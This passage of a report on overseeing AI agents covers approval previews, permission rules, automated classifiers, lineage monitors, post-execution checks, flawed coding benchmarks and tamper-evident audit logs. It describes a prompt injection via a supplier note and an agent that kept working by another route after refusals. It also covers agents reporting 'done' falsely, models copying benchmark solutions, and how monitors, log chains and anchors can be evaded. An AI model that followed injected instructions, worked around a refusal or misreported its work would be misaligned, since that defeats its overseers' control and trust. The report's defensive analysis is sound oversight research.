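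Developers who inspect diffs were an exception. For four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, they were less likely to approve without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All of these answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

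People care about approving an action when it is final and others will see it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send emails and run commands. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it first. Every student mentioned the missing confirmation, and 18 of the 20 said they had wanted a preview. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, this task averaged 4.65, while the other four averaged between 2.40 and 2.85.

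The most consequential task, in which the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, scored lowest at 2.40. Students could still check that answer before acting on it, but nobody could recall the email. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when people find the work acceptable but wish the agent had asked first. One student told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop before sending. The tasks differed in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of an outside recipient. It also measured what students wanted and didn't test whether they would have caught a mistake in the preview.

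### Previews organised by consequence

If people neglect previews partly because the previews contain little useful information, more informative ones should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using actions that look harmless on their own.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. A reviewer can see that the user has forbidden sending the file only by connecting the attachment with the earlier copying and the original restriction.

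The researchers designed a preview that shows the reviewer how the proposed action relates to the user's restriction. It quotes the restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Text directly above the decision buttons explains that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass that material to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events that this explanation is based on. The preview doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer decides whether it is one.

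Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. This gave 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
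| The user's restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the third, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Fatigue can hardly explain the 55.0%, because nobody had to make more than 12 decisions and reviewing was the whole task. Reviewers given a short description lacked the facts they needed, and supplying those facts accounted for most of the improvement.

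It is uncertain whether the consequence-based preview reduces unsafe approvals. After statistical adjustment, it lowered them by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it includes no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

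The consequence statement has to come from somewhere, and the agent's own account would be a poor source. The design relies on a separate program, a lineage monitor, which works as follows:

1. It records every tool call, with the actual arguments and effects.
2. It keeps a graph of how files and permissions relate, with links for "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to".
3. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assumes that the file may contain something from every input the agent used.
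4. Before an action with outside consequences, it works out the combined effect and compares this with the user's restriction.
5. It classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the history is incomplete.

The third step has a simple formal version. If the agent writes file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, and L(z) stands for everything in the ancestry of z, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

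The new file inherits the whole ancestry of all its inputs. This can overstate what the file contains, but it prevents sensitive origins from dropping out of the record.

The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the researchers tested the monitor separately. Of 120 violations, it detected 107, missed 7 and classed 6 as unknown. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. The full version detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps.

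The monitor can also block actions without human approval. In 120 runs of one small agent under attack, this cut the share with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. However, few companies have a complete record of every tool their agents use. When the record had gaps, the monitor found only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every unknown case reduced legitimate completions to 76.7%.

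If a summary is clear but wrong, its clarity may lead the reviewer to stop looking, which is another example of automation bias. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose a follow-up experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a new way of displaying the long trace of steps an agent leaves behind. The display helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong. The participants all worked for one large technology company and were checking completed tasks, so the result may not transfer directly to approving previews.

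The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An approver's stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that they checked the right thing.

### Rules written in advance

Letting people decide once also spares them repeated decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

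One group approved or refused every action. A second group received only the actions that a language model had flagged in an earlier review. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
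| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided every time. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

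The rules did little because people avoided committing to "allow" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

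Participants in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control. Yan suggests warning people about what an "ask" rule leaves undecided and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient.

In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants saw far fewer prompts than the first group did. They still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. Some participants may have wanted the actions they approved, as a traveller might welcome a call to the airport that she never asked for. The study defined overreach by the assigned task rather than by what each person wanted, and no real money or data was at stake. Even so, the result gives little support to the hope that people will review well once software shows them only the requests that matter.

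### Automated review or better previews

These studies bear on a dispute about what to do with approval prompts. Anthropic wants software to take over routine approvals, because people who must approve everything end up reading very little. Hossain and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the prompts, which typically leave out what reviewers need to know.

The main argument against relying on better previews is the time and effort they take. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds with the consequence-based preview, and at that rate a hundred decisions would take 55 minutes. They also found both detailed interfaces markedly more demanding than the short description. Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues accept that habituation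 becomes the main danger when unsafe requests are rare, as they are in most workplaces.

They reply that people need not see everything. Software should block violations it can clearly identify and refer uncertain cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. People would then have far fewer previews to read and more time for each.

The 13.6% detection rate comes from ordinary permission prompts, so it reflects the prompts as well as the people. Automated review has weaknesses too. The classifier's typical mistake is misjudging consent, the one thing the user could settle by answering a question. When it wrongly allows an action, nobody reviews it before it runs, and there is no approver to ask about it later. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practised people become at catching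 its remaining failures.

Anthropic can answer that the fair comparison is between Auto Mode and what users actually do, and many of them had already switched the prompts off. It concedes that Auto Mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

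Both sides would let software review routine cases and have people review the rest. The case for automation is strong for routine commands, even allowing for Anthropic's commercial interest, because the testers caught almost nothing that the classifier missed, and users who have turned prompts off don't review commands.

For irreversible actions such as deleting customer accounts, there is less evidence, but it favours rare prompts that contain much more information. None of these studies tested the most important case, an occasional unsafe request shown in a well-organised preview to someone who sees few other prompts. Anthropic's testers saw ordinary prompts, Hossain's volunteers expected trouble, and seven of the ten prompts that Yan's second group received were for unrequested actions.

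### What makes an approval a decision

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as an added layer meant to let people notice that a system is malfunctioning and step in. Clicking "approve" is not enough for this, because the person also needs time, information, competence and the power to refuse.

People often skimp on review to save time. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, half of the developers said they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. There is an economic reason for this, since effective oversight can cost enough to defeat the purpose of using an agent (*Regulating AI Agents*). When an organisation sets deadlines that leave no time for review, it is in practice choosing not to review the agent's work.

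Reviewers need information about the actual risk before the change is made. Shi and DiFranzo add that reviewers need an independent basis for judgement, so they can't rely only on the agent's description of its own action. Giving reviewers more material is not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A useful preview would therefore also state what it can't show, such as "this count may change before the deletion runs".

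Competence means knowing what the evidence implies. Some participants in the same study had the right evidence but misread it. A competent approver of the account deletion would need to know how the company defines "inactive" and which other programs change that status. A junior colleague who maintains the customer database might know this even if a senior programmer from another team doesn't.

The power to refuse is partly technical and partly social. Technically, a refusal has to stop the action and stay in force. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits he had set. The researchers recommend letting people choose between refusing a single action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out a whole approach,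 such as attempting anything that needs the password.

Refusing must not be socially harder for the approver than approving. Developers will learn to approve if they have to explain every delay but never an approval.

An organisation can test whether its own approvers meet these conditions by using the same method as Anthropic's vendor. It could occasionally replace a preview's text with a request that anyone paying attention should refuse, make sure that approving it does nothing, and count the refusals. If nearly everyone approves, the approvals in its log are poor evidence that anyone considered the actions.

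## Checking the result after execution

Commit gates let some wrong actions through, and people approve others they should have refused. Checking the result after execution is then the first chance to notice the mistake. The check can compare the result with the request, the approved preview or the agent's own report. In the hypothetical deletion case, these three comparisons lead to different conclusions.

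### Request, preview and report

The employee asked the agent to delete inactive accounts, the engineer approved a preview showing 312 of them, and the system deleted 352. Suppose the agent then reported "done".

The result matches the request, because all 352 accounts were inactive when the deletion ran. The employee may have meant the accounts that were inactive when she asked, but she didn't specify that, and most requests are about as imprecise.

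Of the three comparisons, only the one with the approved preview shows that the company deleted 40 accounts too many. The company can identify those 40 if it kept the preview's list of 312 account numbers, but not if it kept only the total.

Checking the result against the agent's report would reveal no error, because "done" is too vague to contradict. If the agent had written "I deleted 312 inactive accounts", perhaps repeating the number from the preview, anyone who counted the deleted accounts would have caught the error. Companies should therefore want reports specific enough that a check could prove them wrong.

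The comparisons also point to different causes. If the result doesn't match the request, the agent probably misunderstood the request. If the result doesn't match the preview, that suggests the data changed after the approval or the software ran something other than what the preview showed. A report can be false even when the action was good, and it then misinforms everyone who relies on it. An agent can fail in more than one of these ways at once, as Shapira and colleagues' email agent did.

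### Reading the system's state afresh

The simplest checker ignores the agent's message and queries the database to see what the data looks like at that moment. The query should not use the tool that made the change, because a tool that miscounts once may well do so again. Zheng and colleagues found that an independent data source helps more than a second model in checks before an action, and this probably applies to checks afterwards too.

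Reading the data again after an action can still give a misleading result. Many databases answer queries from copies that lag behind the original, so a check that runs too early may show accounts that no longer exist. Other programs may also have changed the data since the action.

To make the check automatic, a programmer writes postconditions, which are statements that must be true once the action is complete. Here are three candidates for the deletion:

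- No inactive accounts remain.
- None of the 312 approved accounts remains.
- Every account that was not on the approved list still exists.

Deleting 352 accounts satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third. The first two describe what the action should achieve, and a programmer would probably write them first. The third takes more work to specify because it covers everything the action should leave alone, which is the rest of the database.

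Reconciliation compares two records that ought to agree, as an accountant compares a ledger with a bank statement. Suppose the company had 10,000 accounts before the deletion and its separate sign-up records show 7 new customers overnight. With 312 approved deletions, it should have 10,000 + 7 − 312 = 9,695 accounts in the morning. It has 9,655, so 40 are unaccounted for. Reconciliation doesn't require knowing how the agent works, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If the sign-up records had also omitted 40 new customers, the totals would have agreed.

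### Test suites that are themselves wrong

When an agent changes a program, a test suite usually checks the result. This is a set of small programs that run the changed code and compare its behaviour with what the test writers expected. Passing shows that the code behaved as expected in the cases tested. But tests can reject correct work and accept incomplete work, and two audits by OpenAI in 2026 found both problems.

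The audits concern SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem and writes a fix, which is checked with hidden tests. For the version called SWE-bench Verified, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems from the benchmark's 500. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark was flawed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts.

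The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details missing from the description. One task was to make a diagram tool read type annotations in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For example, one task was described as fixing a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

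An auditor who samples only failed results will mostly find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lax pass results that should have failed, so the auditor has to sample passed results as well.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks and that engineers judged 249 of these broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The most common flaw, found in 9.4% of all tasks, was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

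Checking that a result is correct also doesn't show how the agent produced it. The company Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A company that only needs a bug fixed may not mind, but passing the test with a copied solution doesn't measure the model's ability to fix bugs.

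An investigator needs the version of the tests that ran, because a log entry of "All tests passed" doesn't show that the change was right.

### A second model as judge

Some requirements are hard to test with a program, such as whether a letter answers a customer's complaint. A company can instead ask a second model whether the result matches the request. A positive answer shows only that the model found no mismatch in what it was given. If it was given the agent's summary but not the system's state, it was mostly checking whether the summary is plausible.

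The SWE-bench Pro audit gives some idea of how such judges perform when they can investigate. OpenAI had agents examine the flagged tasks, and the agents could read each project's code and run its tests. After several passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. Even if the engineers agreed with all 200, the process missed at least 49 of the tasks they considered broken, or about one in five.

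It was weakest on lax tests, which it found in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. This weakness matters in a checker because lax tests let bad work pass. False alarms seem to have been rarer, because "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. These figures come from a model and a researcher working together on tasks that a filter had already marked as suspicious, so a model judging ordinary work alone could do better or worse.

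### Human review and the volume of AI output

A competent person can notice problems that no one thought to specify, including that the request itself was a mistake. But people also miss things. Three engineers had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before a later audit found flaws in 82 of them. The auditors had an advantage because a strong model's repeated failures had shown them where to look.

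Outside experts can also find errors in results that a company was confident in. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts to solve ten research-level mathematics problems, and these attempts are hard to verify without specialists. After specialists responded, OpenAI considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* recounts.

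On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model had largely written. Most of the results took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Human checking is much slower. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

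OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error after publication. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

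Companies that use agents to write software have a similar problem, because an agent can produce changes faster than reviewers can read them. Reviewers who fall behind can take longer, read less, or hand some of the checking to a machine.

### Formal proof checking

Mathematicians faced this choice long before language models. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, included hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

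Lean is a programming language for this purpose. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, meaning a specification of a kind of object, and a proof as a program that produces an object of that type. Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. "a is even" means that there is a whole number m with a = 2m. Likewise, b = 2n for some n.
2. To prove that a + b is even, the program has to produce a whole number k with a + b = 2k.
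3. It takes m and n and returns k = m + n, together with a derivation of 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) from the rules of arithmetic.
4. Lean checks that every step follows its rules, and rejects the proof if one doesn't.

The proof checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. It doesn't use the author's explanation, so its result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether the model's reasoning made sense along the way. Of all the checkers discussed here, it requires the least trust in the system whose work it checks.

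A proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong statement. If someone defined "even" as "divisible by 4", Lean would accept a valid proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", but the proof wouldn't cover 2 + 6. Someone could also add an assumption that makes the conclusion trivial.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced its best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It published a paper together with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the code does not faithfully translate the paper. The Lean version often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper's corresponding results do, and one mismatch concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

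The mathematician Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, nevertheless thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the result is sound but its explanation is unverified, much like when an agent completes a task but incorrectly describes how it did so. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds could be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

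The software developer gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping theorem statements in their own files, apart from the proofs, using separate tools to confirm that each proof matches its statement, and having human experts approve the statements. The experts then have to read only a few lines of definitions and claims, while the computer checks the pages of proof.

Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier, smaller batch. It said in *Ten advances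 in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

Formal proof is suited to agents' actions only when someone can state the requirement exactly. A company might prove that its deletion tool deletes only accounts on a given list, but it can't prove that the list contains the right customers.

### Certificates that each change was permitted

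A narrower question is whether each lasting change corresponds to an action that someone had permitted. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a system that answers it automatically. Their "proof" is a record that passes a fixed set of checks and earns a signed certificate. It works as follows:

1. A contract, here a machine-readable permission, sets out who is acting, which operations are allowed, which policy applies and for how long.
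2. For each action with effects, a gateway signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. Only one component, the effector, holds the credentials needed to change data. Before each change, it sends an entry to a recorder and waits until the recorder has sealed it.
4. A validator later examines the whole record and issues the certificate only if every check passes.

With C for the contract, T for the record of events and R for the information needed to replay them, the rule is

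PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⇔ WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

WF means that the record is well formed. I₁ requires a valid, unrevoked permission at the start, and I₂ requires an earlier "allow" decision that covers each change. I₃ requires that no denied action caused a change. I₄ and I₅ₐ concern tampering and replay.

Rhodes and Kang also put a limit on how often an attacker could obtain a certificate for a record that breaks one of the system's guarantees:

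chance of a false certificate ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible term covers forged signatures and broken cryptography. The other three terms are the chances that a change goes unrecorded, that an input goes undeclared and that the recorder's clock fails. Better cryptography doesn't reduce any of them. The chance of an unrecorded change depends largely on whether the effector is the only component with the credentials. If an administrator's old password still works, changes made with it never reach the validator.

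Every change should have a log entry, but the log may also contain an entry for a change that never happened if the database fails just after the recorder seals the entry. Someone still has to check the actual state of the database.

In a prototype on a single machine, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. Rhodes and Kang tampered with some records and built others to bypass the gateway, and the validator rejected all of them in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. They note that this result follows from the validator's design, so the test confirms that the mechanism works but not that it is secure. Both researchers work for the company that developed the system.

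Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a certificate doesn't show that the permission was wise. If the contract allowed the agent to delete inactive accounts, deleting 352 of them would earn a valid certificate. To exclude the other 40, the contract would have to limit the permission to the 312 approved account numbers.

### What a checker's alarms are worth

All of these checkers make mistakes, and their error rates can be misleading unless the number of wrong actions is also known. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 50 are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 4% of the correct ones.

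| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct actions | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The checker raises 78 alarms, of which 40 are real, so almost half are false even though it flags only 4% of correct actions. Among the 922 actions that pass, 10 are wrong, so a pass reduces the chance of an error from 5% to about 1.1%. If a person needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm, all 78 take 13 hours.

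If the agent improves and only 5 of its 1,000 actions are wrong, the same checker catches 4 of them and raises about 40 false alarms, so only one alarm in eleven is real. The people investigating the alarms may start dismissing them, much as people stop reading approval requests.

If a second checker had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would find 8 of the 10 missed actions and raise about 36 more false alarms. But it might find none of the missed actions if both checkers read the same outdated copy of the database.

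### Undoing the damage

Finding an error is more useful if someone can still repair it. Patil and colleagues based *GoEX*, a 2024 design for software that runs actions proposed by language models, on this idea. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the proposal beforehand. Running the action first is acceptable only if someone can undo it or the system limits the damage it can do.

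Undoing an action means restoring an earlier state. This works well for files with a stored history or a container with a snapshot, but it is harder in a busy database. If the company restored its whole customer database to the moment before the deletion, it would lose every order placed since. To keep those orders, it would have to recover only the 40 accounts and their invoices from a backup and merge them into the current data.

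A better deletion tool would mark accounts as deleted, hide them, and erase them only after 30 days. The company would have a month to find the mistake and could reverse it by removing the mark. Somebody has to build the tool this way before anything goes wrong, and the delay isn't suitable where the law requires immediate erasure.

When no one can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the effect. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge but doesn't remove it from history, and the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. OpenAI also took a compensating action when it marked its three faulty manuscripts as withdrawn, with a note explaining the error, but anyone who had already read them had read a wrong proof. A compensating action can fail or run twice, so it needs its own check, preferably not by the agent whose mistake it repairs.

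Limiting damage helps even when the damage can't be repaired. A tool with a limit of 320 account deletions at once would have blocked the request to delete all 352. If the accounts had been deleted in batches of ten, and the results compared with the approved list after each batch, at most ten customers would have lost their accounts before the process stopped.

A check after execution can't prevent the harm from an irreversible effect, but it can stop a repeat, identify the people affected and give the company accurate information for them. Suppose the system had also emailed each customer at the time of the deletion to confirm that the account was closed. The company could use the next morning's check to identify the 40 people it needed to write to again, but they would already have read the first email.

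## What the log must record and how tampering is detected

In the invented example, anyone comparing the 352 deleted accounts with the 312 approved ones the next morning has to rely on what the audit log recorded, and the company must be able to show that nobody has changed the log since it was written.

### What an investigator needs

The table lists what the log should contain, with the matching details from the deletion case.

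| Record | In the deletion case | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee's identity and exact words | Whether the agent did what she asked |
| Delegated authority | The permission that let the agent delete accounts, who granted it and when it expires | Whether the agent could act on her behalf |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the tools and the policy in force | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
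| Inputs and retrieved data | The account data the agent read, and its age | Whether the agent worked from outdated data |
| Tool calls and results | The full arguments and the tool's reply | Whether the call matched the preview |
| Approval | The preview as the engineer saw it, and her answer | What she agreed to |
| Blocked attempts and retries | Any earlier deletion that a policy check refused | Whether the final call got around a refusal |
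| Final state | The remaining accounts, read from the database | Whether the tool's reply was accurate |

An approval entry with only a name and the word "approved" is of little use. Even recording the exact command doesn't show what the approver knew, because some approval windows in Wang's cases didn't disclose what the command did.

A missing entry is ambiguous. If the log contains no approval for an action, either nobody approved it or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that the log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase to distinguish these cases. An entry such as "no approval required under this policy" would serve the same purpose.

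Log entries also need to link to one another, because a typical trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. If the deletion entry linked to the preview the engineer had approved, an investigator wouldn't have to use timestamps to guess which of several previews it was.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove a short result about missing fields. Let π be a rule that a program can check, F_π the fields it depends on, and S_π the steps that could supply them. Let F̂(s; L) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log L. Then:

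if some f ∈ F_π is absent from F̂(s; L) for every s ∈ S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the record is insufficient. By definition, a verdict requires every field in F_π. The recovered fields, taken together, lack the required field f, so there can be no verdict, regardless of the number of entries.

Suppose the company has four rules about deletions:

| Rule | Fields it depends on |
|---|---|
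| Someone must approve a deletion before it runs | Approval time, deletion time |
| The approver must not be the requester | Approver, requester |
| Only customer-service staff may request deletions | Requester, requester's department |
| One call may delete at most 320 accounts | Number of accounts deleted |

If the log has every field except the requester, nobody can decide whether a deletion followed the second or third rule. Nian and colleagues measure the share of rules that an auditor can decide, which is 50% here. Recording the requester would raise it to 100%.

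This definition is sometimes stricter than an auditor needs. If a rule requires approval before a deletion from someone independent of the requester, a log showing that approval came afterwards is enough to establish a violation, even if it omits the requester's name. But without that name, an auditor could not confirm that a deletion complied.

The log must record the required fields for every action, since the requester's name on one deletion doesn't identify who requested the next. A company can avoid most gaps in its log by writing its rules first, listing the fields each rule depends on, and testing whether a sample log is enough to tell if each rule was followed.

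### A hash chain on four entries

An ordinary database table gives no sign that someone has edited it. A hash chain makes many edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the content of entry i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The deletion could produce these four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

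| i | Entry e_i | Stored hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee requests deletion of inactive accounts | 7c1e |
| 2 | Preview lists 312 accounts | 03fa |
| 3 | Engineer approves deletion of 312 accounts | b85a |
| 4 | Tool deletes 352 accounts | e219 |

Suppose an administrator changes entry 3 so that the engineer appears to have approved all 352 deletions. A verifier recalculates each hash from the entry and the previous entry's stored hash. Entries 1 and 2 still pass. Whether entry 3 and the later entries pass depends on how much of the log the administrator rewrote.

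| What the administrator changes | Check of entry 3 | Check of entry 4 | Comparison with a copy of h₄ kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 only | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Entry 3 and h₃ | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Entry 3, h₃ and h₄ | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the last row, the hashes are all consistent even though the log contains a false entry. The hash function isn't secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every hash from there onwards. Unless a copy of h₄ is kept out of the administrator's reach, checking the chain detects an edit only if some of those hashes weren't recomputed.

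Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and digital signatures. The ranking can mislead, because append-only storage run by somebody outside the company may protect a log better than a hash chain that the company's administrator can rebuild.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside anchoring

With digital signatures, the software that writes the log signs each entry using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered approval. The protection therefore depends on keeping the key from both the administrator and the agent.

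The software has to sign entries as it writes them. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signature, not that it was unaltered before.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. For the four entries:

root = H( H(H(e₁) ‖ H(e₂)) ‖ H(H(e₃) ‖ H(e₄)) )

An outside auditor who holds the root can check that the approval is in the log without reading the rest of it:

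1. The company gives the auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2.
2. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
3. The auditor combines that with the hash of entries 1 and 2, and compares the result with the root.

With a hash chain, the auditor would need every entry after the approval as well. A Merkle proof needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of 10,000 entries takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged.

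Websites' security certificates already depend on public logs of this kind. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the method to agents on personal computers, where no outside provider keeps a log. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware, and built the PunkGo system to provide one. When Zhang changed the third of five entries directly in the database, the altered entry no longer matched the root.

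PunkGo took a median of at most 1.3 milliseconds to process and record an action, and handled about 400 actions a second. That is fast enough for one person's agent, but the prototype scales badly because it loads every stored hash after each action. This made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical.

Someone who controls both the log and the key can alter the log undetected, even if it uses signatures and Merkle trees. Anchoring addresses this by placing the latest hash or root outside the company's control, for example with an auditor or a time-stamping authority (a service that signs a hash and the time). If the company had anchored h₃ just after the approval, a rebuilt chain would not match the anchored value.

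Entries written after the latest anchor are still open to tampering, so with hourly anchors an insider could have up to an hour to rewrite one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for agents, estimates that each outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends requesting them in batches.

A company could also keep two versions of its log and show a different one to each auditor. Anchoring exposes this only if someone compares the hashes the auditors received.

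### What an intact log does not prove

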